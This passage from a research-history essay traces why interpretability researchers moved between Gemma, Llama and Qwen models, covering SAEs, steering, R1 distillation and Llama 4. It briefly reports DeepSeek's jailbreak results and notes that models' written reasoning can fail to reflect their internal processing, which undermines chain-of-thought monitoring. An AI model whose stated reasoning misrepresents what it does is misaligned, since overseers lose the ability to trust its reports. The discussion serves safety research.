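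In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied directly to *AxBench* with *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAEs then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

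This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the first results suggested. It is weaker evidence on how SAEs compare with LoRA, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. Wu and colleagues used every concept they had sampled, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest in *Position* that the findings could be reconciled if SAEs are poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but good ones for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

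The dispute at first kept researchers on Gemma 2, because critics and defenders needed the same SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen could hardly have answered *AxBench* using another model. But the main practical lesson of the DeepMind results was that linear probes work very well and need very little compute. Anyone can train a probe on any open-weight model, so researchers who switched to probes no longer needed Gemma Scope.

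### Which research the tools could move

Gemma Scope gave researchers the most reason to use Gemma when they were studying SAEs themselves or doing circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer produce features in the next. Circuit analysis needs SAEs throughout a model. Gemma 2 was the obvious modern choice for this work from July to October 2024, and after that researchers could also choose Llama 3.1 8B. Papers from projects that began in those months would have appeared in late 2024 and 2025, so Gemma Scope can explain why many SAE papers from that period use Gemma.

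Researchers who used steering vectors or probes had much less reason to switch to Gemma, since both are quick to make for any model. Those who fine-tuned models had even less reason, because an SAE can help them see what fine-tuning did to a model but doesn't make the training easier or the result better. People make derivatives by fine-tuning, so Gemma Scope can't have caused the fall in Llama's share of derivatives after August 2024. Gemma's small share of research in general also suggests that Gemma Scope's effect was limited to a specialised field.

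The tools also could not supply a reasoning model. Google's list of open problems included what happens inside a model when it uses a chain of thought, but Google had not trained Gemma 2 to reason at length before answering. When Smith and colleagues turned away from SAEs in March 2025, they named model organisms of deception and "thinking models" among their next subjects, and Gemma Scope was little help in making either.

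## January to July 2025: reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, along with six smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. Most university groups could use only the smaller models. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's example instructions for running it use 16 data-centre GPUs, while five of the six smaller models fit on one.

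### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning (RL), as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model attempts each problem 16 times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each attempt's "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

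Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the only correct attempt out of 16 has an advantage of nearly 4, while a correct attempt on a problem the model almost always solves has an advantage of about 0.25. The model therefore learns most from rare successes. The reward depends on the answer, not on how the model reached it. R1-Zero, a version trained by RL alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, and its answers grew much longer during training.

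DeepSeek made the six smaller models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, without using RL. For about 600,000 of these, an intermediate version of R1 solved each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the solutions that were correct, readable and in one language. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. The examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The smaller models picked up R1's way of working through a problem by learning to predict these texts token by token.

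DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5 32B directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the distilled model with the same base scored 72.6%. For models of this size, distilling R1 took less compute and worked better than direct RL.

| Distilled model | Model it started from | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
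| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

Four of the six distilled models started from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama. The small Llama model was nearly as good as its closest Qwen counterpart, the 7B model. It scored slightly higher on two programming tests and five points lower on AIME, though the Qwen model's base had extra mathematical training.

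Among the distilled models, Qwen's main advantage was in the middle sizes. A group with one 80-gigabyte GPU could run the 32B Qwen model, whose weights take about 64 gigabytes, but the best Llama version it could run was the 8B model, which scored 22 points lower. To match the Qwen model's performance with Llama, the group needed the 70B version and two GPUs. Researchers who needed strong reasoning on modest hardware therefore had a reason to choose Qwen, though Llama 8B was enough for those who only needed a model that reasons at length.

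### Why researchers wanted their own reasoning models

Safety researchers were already monitoring models for misbehaviour by reading their written reasoning. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which it did not. Checking the text against the model's internal processes requires access to its activations. Guo and colleagues expected the distilled models to help people understand how long chains of thought work.

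DeepSeek's own safety tests also raised the question of whether reasoning training makes a model easier to jailbreak, which outsiders could study only with open weights. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, and to 85.9% when the testers added jailbreaks. For DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base but lacks its reasoning training, the figures were 17.6% and 36.4%. The rate for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose only from 9.0% to 12.1%, but DeepSeek suspects that o1 sat behind a strict external filter, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the model without one.

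### Why long chains of thought need new methods

A language model produces each token with one forward pass, in which it runs the text so far through all its layers. Most interpretability methods explain a single pass. For example, the Llama 2 steering experiment described earlier measured the probability of one answer letter, which the model computes in one pass.

The distilled model that Bogdan and colleagues studied wrote an average of 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences, per maths problem. Its answer therefore depends on thousands of forward passes, each using the text produced by earlier ones. A perfect explanation of the last pass might show only that the model copied a number from the line above, while the decision that led to that number could be a hundred sentences earlier.

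A reasoning model normally draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can lead to different chains of thought and different answers. A researcher who studies one chain can't tell whether a given step caused the answer or whether the model would have reached the same answer without it. Finding out takes many runs, and researchers who also want to see or change activations during those runs need a model on hardware they control.

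### Directions for backtracking and doubt

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, June 2025) adapted an existing method to long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered them, and GPT-4o then labelled each passage by its role in the reasoning. The labels included backtracking, where the model drops its current approach and tries another, and uncertainty estimation, where it states how sure it is.

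On 100 of the tasks, five distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average and five ordinary models wrote 14.4. The distilled models devoted a larger share of their sentences to backtracking and expressing doubt. The true difference in length may be larger, because the researchers capped reasoning chains at 1,000 tokens.

They made a steering vector for backtracking much as in the Llama 2 experiment, but compared the average activations in backtracking passages with the average over all the text. They then estimated how strongly the vector would affect the model's next token at each layer, and steered where the effect was largest. In Llama 8B, but not in Qwen 14B, they had to rule out the first few layers because the vectors there mostly matched particular words.

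Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 new tasks, using the distilled versions of Llama 8B, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B. Adding the backtracking or uncertainty vector made the corresponding behaviour more common in all three models, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. They expressed no preference for Llama or Qwen. They pointed out that the distilled models were dense, came in many sizes and matched or beat GPT-4o on several maths and programming tests. Using both families let them show that the method worked on different architectures. They left open whether the method would work on models trained by RL.

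### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues, also in June, dealt with the length of the reasoning by treating each sentence as a unit. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. At every sentence they had the model write 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else there. They defined a sentence's importance as:

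$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability of each final answer when sentence $S$ stays in place. $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes another sentence $T$ instead, and the formula counts only cases where $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same.

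One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20, but the first digit needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and it sharply raised the model's chance of getting the right answer. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that follows from it.

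Across the 20 solutions, sentences stating a plan or expressing doubt affected the answer more than sentences containing calculations. At 100 continuations per sentence and about 144 sentences in each of the 20 solutions, the experiment could have needed nearly 290,000 continuations. A university group could hardly have generated that many with R1 itself.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads, called "receiver heads", focused on a few earlier sentences, often the planning ones. To test whether these heads mattered, the team switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they switched off the strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they switched off other heads from the same layers, so the receiver heads seem to matter moderately more.

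The paper gives no reason for choosing Qwen 14B. The team repeated much of the work on R1-Distill-Llama-8B to test whether the results generalized, and planning and doubt mattered most there too. But in Qwen, the receiver heads gave the most important sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention in the distilled model as in the base model, while in Llama there was no such difference. If the team had tested only Qwen, it could easily have mistaken the increase for a general effect of reasoning training.

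### What a base model adds

In July, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) used only Llama to test whether fine-tuning on R1's solutions had created the ability to backtrack or had built on something already in the base model. The researchers had R1-Distill-Llama-8B respond to 300 prompts and GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through both the distilled model and the original Llama 3.1 8B, and derived a steering vector from each model's layer 10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.

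The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Identical directions score 1, and two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would score close to 0. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as when they added its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. They concluded that the base model already had a direction related to backtracking, and that fine-tuning had trained the model to use it.

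The base model's vector didn't simply make the word "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract. But it is only part of the mechanism, since it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, although the vector had a clearly larger effect.

If Ward and colleagues had studied only the distilled model, they would have found a working vector but couldn't have told whether fine-tuning had created it. They could compare the distilled model with its base model, and move a vector from one to the other, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and has activations of the same size. R1 also has a base model, but that model is as large as R1.

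Researchers could form such pairs in either family. Ward and colleagues did not explain why they chose Llama, but they took their method from the June steering paper, which had already covered the distilled Llama 8B. Llama Scope's SAEs were also available for the base model.

In October, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, using the same Llama pair. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one set of features from two models at once and shows which belong to both and which mainly to one. They reused solutions released with the June steering paper, and picked the 50 features that most promoted the word "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. None of the promoting features belonged only to the base model. Strengthening some of the suppressing features made the model start over or express doubt. One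 would expect such reuse of earlier work if comparability kept researchers on Llama.

### How far distilled models represent other reasoning models

Later results from other pairs cast doubt on how much of the distilled models' reasoning was already in their base models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models, eight based on Qwen and one on Llama, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (October 2025). In each pair, they let the base model write the solution. Where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they steered the base model with a vector for the kind of reasoning step that the reasoning model's activations indicated. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed.

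The method closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by RL alone, all based on Qwen2.5, and about 11% for the four distilled models. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.6% on a set of school maths problems by itself and 44.0% with the vectors, compared with 94.3% for the distilled version. The researchers concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture distilled models less well.

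This is consistent with the finding of Ward and colleagues, who also failed to make base Llama backtrack. But it suggests that the existing direction they found accounts for only a small part of what the distilled Llama learned. The failure probably has little to do with Llama itself, because the method didn't work for the smallest distilled Qwen model either. The study can't settle this, because it included only one Llama pair and none trained by RL.

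Many of these experiments relied on the word "wait", which the distilled models picked up from R1. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained by RL from bases that hardly ever wrote "wait". RL raised their accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still almost never used the word. Of 14 models that started from such bases and were fine-tuned on written reasoning, 13 picked it up. R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. Ward and colleagues, who counted "wait" and "hmm", were therefore partly measuring a pattern that Llama had learned from R1. Their experiment still shows how the distilled model produces that pattern, but a model trained by RL alone may work differently.

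Researchers who wanted to study the effects of RL had a stronger reason to choose Qwen. All the models trained by RL alone in the October comparison had Qwen bases, and none of the 18 that Kou and colleagues examined started from Llama. From mid-2025, researchers took up the separate question of whether RL also works better on Qwen.

### More use of Qwen and a longer life for Llama 3

In the first half of 2025, researchers studying chains of thought began to use Qwen widely but also kept using Llama. Of the three experiments from June and July, one used Llama alone, one used both families for its main results, and one used mainly Qwen with Llama as a check. Because DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Llama as well as Qwen, a Llama model from July 2024 remained useful for new questions more than a year later. Without the Llama distillations, all three teams might have had to leave Llama.

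These papers are weak evidence about the field as a whole because they reflect the choices of one network of researchers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is an author of all three and of both October papers. Still, none of the five used Gemma, even though Nanda's own team had built good tools for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope. Gemma 2 had no distilled version of R1, and for these questions a model's reasoning mattered more than the tools available for it.

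Llama's share of new derivatives had been falling since August 2024, so the distilled models can't have started its decline. They probably made Qwen more familiar to alignment researchers, who until then had less reason to use it. They also stayed in use long after newer reasoning models came out. Qwen3, released in April, let users switch reasoning on and off, but none of the three summer papers used it, perhaps because the projects were already under way. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) still used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training one SAE on its activations with the chain of thought and another on its activations without it.

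## April 2025: Llama 4 is released without a small dense model

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Neither could replace Llama 3.1 8B for a group with one GPU. The Llama 4 models were the first Llama models with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, and they accept images as well as text. According to Meta's release post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Scout has 109 billion parameters and 16 experts, and Maverick has 400 billion parameters and 128 experts. Both use 17 billion parameters for each token. Meta was still training a third model, Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active.

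Llama 3 had also started with only two sizes, but one of them was 8B. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped that Llama 4 would gain more sizes, as Llama 3 had. Willison also recorded that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced in January that "Llama 4 mini" was done with pre-training, though this may have been an early name for Scout. After the release, Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 8B had been the most popular Llama 3 model and that a Llama 4 counterpart, code-named "Little Llama", was coming.

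Meta doesn't seem to have released Little Llama. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent technical summary, lists only Scout, Maverick and a 12B classifier that flags unsafe content. The menu on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page lists a newer series called Muse but no Llama generation after Llama 4.

### How routing works, and why every expert stays in memory

In each layer of a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. In an MoE layer the experts take its place, and a small extra network called a router chooses among them. The router takes the token's activations and computes a score for each expert. The model keeps the experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights, and gives all the other experts a weight of zero. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) write the output of the layer in *The Expert Strikes Back* as:

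$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input activations, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $g_i$ is its weight and $N$ is the number of experts. An expert with a weight of zero is not run for that token. In Maverick, MoE layers alternate with dense ones, and each MoE layer sends every token to one shared expert and one of 128 others.

The model repeats this choice for every token in every MoE layer, so a user can't know in advance which experts a text will need. If a router sent each token to one of 16 experts and used them all equally often, the chance that a given expert was still unused after 100 tokens would be about 1 in 640. A single paragraph therefore needs nearly all the experts. A program can keep idle experts in ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU when a token is routed to them, but copying takes much longer than the calculation.

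The mixture-of-experts design suits a company with many users, because each token takes little compute and the combined traffic keeps all the experts in use. A student running one experiment needs just as much memory, but most of it sits idle.

### The memory arithmetic

The table shows the memory needed to store the weights at the usual two bytes per parameter, to store them at four bits (half a byte) per parameter, and to do full fine-tuning at about 16 bytes per parameter. Those 16 bytes are two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should change it), four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Activations take additional memory in all three cases.

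| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 2 bytes | Weights at 4 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 218 GB | 55 GB | 1,744 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 800 GB | 200 GB | 6,400 GB |

At two bytes per parameter, Scout needs three 80-gigabyte GPUs and Maverick needs ten. A standard server has only eight, so Meta also supplied an 8-bit version of Maverick's chat model.

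Meta advertised Scout as fitting on a single H100, an 80 GB GPU, but this requires 4-bit loading, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. Willison quoted measurements from a high-memory Mac, where Scout took up 60.7 GB at 4 bits and 215.8 GB at 16 bits. The 4-bit version would leave less than 20 GB of an H100's memory for everything else. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that even two 4090s, the best consumer GPUs of the previous generation, could not hold the 4-bit version.

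Rounding is a particular drawback in white-box research because it slightly changes the activations that researchers want to measure. They can still do the research, but they have to show that the rounding didn't cause their findings. Researchers who use 8B models can avoid this problem. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which uses activations to detect environmental and social themes in company texts, specifies that Llama 3.1 8B ran without such rounding.

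The gap is widest for fine-tuning, which more than two-thirds of the papers in the CSET study involved. A full fine-tuning run of Llama 3.1 8B just about fits on two 80 GB GPUs, while Scout needs 22. LoRA needs less memory because it trains only a small number of added weights, but the original model must still be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, that takes 16 GB for the 8B model and 218 GB for Scout.

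Computation was much less of a problem. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, which gives 16 billion operations for Llama 3.1 8B, 34 billion for Scout and 140 billion for the 70B model. Scout needs about twice as much computation per token as the 8B model and a quarter as much as the 70B.

For laboratories that ran the 70B model, Scout was a plausible successor. In Meta's tests, which *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces, the base version of Scout scored 79.6% on MMLU, compared with 79.3% for the base Llama 3.1 70B. Maverick scored 85.5%, compared with 85.2% for the 405B. Scout needs 56% more memory than the 70B, and Maverick needs about as much as the 405B. Llama 4 replaced the larger Llama 3 models fairly well but left groups with one GPU without a successor to the 8B.

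### What the MoE design changes for white-box methods

Even a laboratory with enough GPUs has to adapt its methods to an MoE model, partly because of the software. To read or change part of a dense model, researchers usually attach a small function to a named component, such as the feed-forward network in layer 12. Programs often store all the experts in an MoE layer as one large block of numbers, so there is no separate component for each expert to which researchers can attach a function. The documentation for the *qwen3_moe module* in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, describes this arrangement for Qwen3's MoE models. The module also can't handle versions of Qwen3 that mix dense and MoE layers. Maverick mixes them too, though Llama 4 would need its own module anyway.

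Routing also complicates experiments that change activations. If a researcher adds a steering vector in layer 10, the routers in later layers receive different inputs and may send the token to different experts. The change in the model's answer then comes partly from the vector and partly from the switch of experts. In a dense model, the later layers apply the same weights whatever the researcher adds. The researcher can force the MoE model to keep its original routing, but then the model runs in a way it never would by itself.

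Another problem is that most experts are inactive for most tokens. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens for each concept they studied, but could test an expert only on the tokens that reached it. If a model with 128 experts uses eight per token and spreads the tokens evenly, about 310 of the 5,000 reach each expert. With the same even spread, about 39 would reach each routed expert in Maverick, which uses one of 128 per token. Each routed expert also gets less fine-tuning data, since it learns only from the tokens it receives.

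These problems mainly affect research on the experts themselves. Probes, steering vectors and many SAEs work on the residual stream, which both MoE and dense models have. A researcher can train a probe on the residual stream without knowing which experts contributed to it.

### Evidence that MoE models are open to interpretation

Some recent work suggests that experts may be easier to understand than the parts of a dense model. Herbst and colleagues, at the University of Hamburg, presented theirs at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked how far individual neurons, meaning single numbers inside a feed-forward network, stand for one concept each. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept they ranked the neurons by how differently each one behaved when the concept was present:

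$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $y$ is 1 for tokens that have the concept and 0 for other tokens. The team trained a simple classifier on the top $k$ neurons, for $k$ from 1 to 64, and tested it on tokens it had not seen. If the classifier does well with a single neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if it needs dozens, the model has spread the concept over many neurons that also do other things.

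With one neuron, MoE experts often came close to a perfect score, while the dense models did clearly worse. The gap narrowed as the number of neurons, $k$, grew. In a comparison meant to control for total size, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, still did better than a dense 7B model from the same family. MoE models that used a smaller fraction of their experts also scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

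Some of this advantage may come from the method. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert anywhere in an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, which gave them 6,144 candidates, compared with 36 in the dense Qwen3 4B. With that many candidates, some would score well by chance. The same problem affects the trend across MoE models, because those that use a smaller fraction of their experts tend to have more of them. The results do rule out the idea that MoE models are too tangled to interpret, but they don't establish how much clearer their neurons are than those of dense models.

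Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, made use of the routing itself. They trained an SAE on the output of an MoE layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum over the active experts, so the activation of each SAE feature splits exactly into a part from each expert:

$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j\, W_i \cdot u_j + b_i$$

In this formula, $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its router weight, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the SAE's encoder weights and constant for an active feature $i$. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its positive contributions on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. In the three layers the team studied, 85–93% of the features had one or two dominant experts, meaning experts that supplied at least a fifth of the total. One expert dealt mainly with Java and Android code and another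 with code for web pages, a division that isn't built into a dense model.

The work took a lot of computing power, however. Each SAE had about a million features, and most of the team worked at ByteDance, which has far more computing power than a university group. *SAE Interprets MoE* is evidence that researchers can interpret MoE models, but not that a small group can do it easily.

In another, much smaller experiment, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer MoE model and a five-layer dense model on the same billion tokens, then compared their features with a crosscoder. They found 910 features that belonged mainly to the MoE model, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense one and 18,940 that the two seemed to share. Settings recommended in earlier work gave poor results, and one had to be set several times higher. Chaudhari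 and colleagues suspect this was because they trained the two models separately, whereas earlier researchers compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. If so, two separately trained dense models would cause the same difficulty.

All this work came out in 2026, too late to reassure anyone choosing a model in April 2025. A researcher with a deadline had good reason to avoid an architecture that few people had studied, and later in 2025 Neel Nanda also advised researchers to prefer dense models. But Llama 4's size was a more basic obstacle. A small group can try out methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which takes about 61 GB at two bytes per parameter and fits on one 80 GB GPU, but can't load Scout on the same GPU at normal precision.

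### The largest model that fits on one A100

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose their models, which few teams do. They picked several prominent open-weight families and took the most recent release of each on Hugging Face when they ran the experiments. From each release, they used the largest model that would run on one A100, their biggest GPU. These were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS-20b, OLMo 2 13B, Pythia 12B, GPT-2-XL and Llama 3.1 8B.

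The Llama on this list doesn't follow from the rule. The team ran at least some of the experiments after OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20b in August 2025, when Llama 4 was the most recent Llama release. The A100 must have been the 80 GB version, because Gemma 3 27B takes 54 GB, and Llama 4 Scout would have fitted on it only with 4-bit loading. The team apparently went back to an older release that had a suitable model, though it doesn't mention Llama 4 when explaining the rule. It also passed over Llama 3.2, which had an 11B model that reads images and would have fitted easily, so habit or a preference for text-only models may have mattered too.

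The study by McCoy and colleagues is clearer evidence about architecture, because GPT-OSS-20b's MoE design evidently didn't deter them from choosing it for the most demanding part of their work. They were testing whether language models represent a sentence as words in particular roles, such as subject and object, and found signs of this in all seven models. In GPT-OSS-20b, they then replaced the activations for the input, at every layer and token, with the output of an equation, and the model's answers stayed largely the same. They could also edit the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. This took just over 3,000 GPU hours.

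Size doesn't explain every omission of Llama 4. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) covers 15 model families, including nine Llama 3 models but none from Llama 4. It includes two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it didn't exclude MoE models. It also includes a 104B model from the Command-R family, which needs almost as much memory as Scout. The researchers may have left out Llama 4 because it had no range of sizes to compare, or because they had little interest in it.

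People who only needed a model's answers could use Llama 4 without any of these problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests how well models, including Scout and Maverick, solve physics problems. It sent its questions to the models through OpenRouter.

### Weak reception and the leaderboard dispute

The release also went badly for reasons unrelated to memory. Meta had advertised a second-place score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters, and it changed its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data,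 found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there just before the release.

Zuckerberg replied on the podcast that tuning a version of Maverick to top the ranking had been fairly easy and that the released model had no such tuning, as Willison reported. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that different versions of the model were used for different tests. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

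A poor leaderboard result should matter less to white-box researchers than to companies choosing a product. McCoy and colleagues, for example, still used GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. But researchers need to know which model a published score describes, especially when comparing their own results with it. They also like to know how a developer trained the model. Meta had published long papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the OSAI Index, a European guide to the openness of AI models, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper on Llama 4.

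Llama 4 also had practical problems in its first days. When Willison asked Scout to summarise an online discussion, one hosted copy repeated fragments of sentences until it reached the length limit, while another gave a short but sensible answer. Meta attributed such reports to services that had not yet set up the models properly, and expected the setup to take several days. A fault like that would ruin an interpretability experiment, but it could hardly have kept researchers away for a year.

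The longer-lasting damage was probably inside Meta. LeCun recalled that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. This may be why Little Llama never appeared, though LeCun didn't mention it. If so, the poor reception affected small research groups mainly by ending their chance of getting a new 8B model.

### The licence in the European Union

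Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Scout and Maverick take images, so the restriction covers every general-purpose model in Llama 4.

The clause makes an exception for end users of a product or service that contains such a model. A researcher in Berlin may therefore use a chatbot built on Scout, but the standard licence does not allow them to download and alter the weights, which white-box research requires. It is unclear whether the clause covers universities, because it refers to companies and individuals. Meta invites researchers and academic institutions to write to it if the terms prohibit their use, and decides case by case. Few groups would start a project on that basis if they could download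 Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no such exclusion.

The restriction dates back to Llama 3.2, the first Llama generation with models that read images, according to Meta's FAQ. It did not apply to Llama 3's text-only models. When the Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause covered Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's account began its reply by saying that the model is text only. Llama 4 had no text-only version for European researchers to use.

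The Hannover study of safety across languages used Llama 3.1 8B in August 2026, and Herbst and colleagues in Hamburg used Llama 3.2 3B as one of their dense comparison models. These choices by European groups are what one would expect if the licence clause mattered, but they are weak evidence that it did, because Scout's memory demands gave small groups in both Europe and the United States a reason to avoid that model. The clause also can't explain why researchers in China or the United States chose Qwen.

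Meta's other terms probably made little difference to the choice between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Both licences require anyone who distributes a model trained with the help of Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name and include a copy of the licence, which is a small nuisance for a team that wants to share a model organism.

### Llama 3.1 8B still worked

Researchers who already used Llama 3.1 8B could keep using it after April 2025 with the same GPU and tools. In September 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, an interpretability study, still used it on a single A40, a 48 GB GPU. The study's other two models were Gemma 2 2B, which ran on a laptop, and Qwen3 4B. In November 2026, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, which trained probes on each layer of several models, used Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

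*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses Llama 3.1 8B because earlier research had shown that it works well on activation-based tasks. It uses the Qwen3 models because they came out in 2025 and do well at reasoning. By then, researchers had reason to pick Llama for its track record and another family for its newer abilities.

Llama 4 did not include a small dense model, so research groups that wanted a recent model for one GPU had to look elsewhere. Groups content with a model from July 2024 could stay with Llama. Llama's position would therefore weaken gradually as its last small model aged, rather than suddenly in April, and the effect would be greater for new projects than for existing ones.

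An 8B Llama 4 might not have kept researchers who studied chains of thought unless it also came in a reasoning version. Meta released no reasoning model with Scout and Maverick, only a web page announcing that one was coming soon. Before the end of April, Alibaba had released small dense models that could reason.

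## April to September 2025: Qwen3 becomes a recommended starting model

Alibaba announced Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, just over three weeks after Llama 4 came out. Alibaba (2025) listed six dense models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B) and two MoE models (30B with 3B active parameters and 235B with 22B active). According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them.

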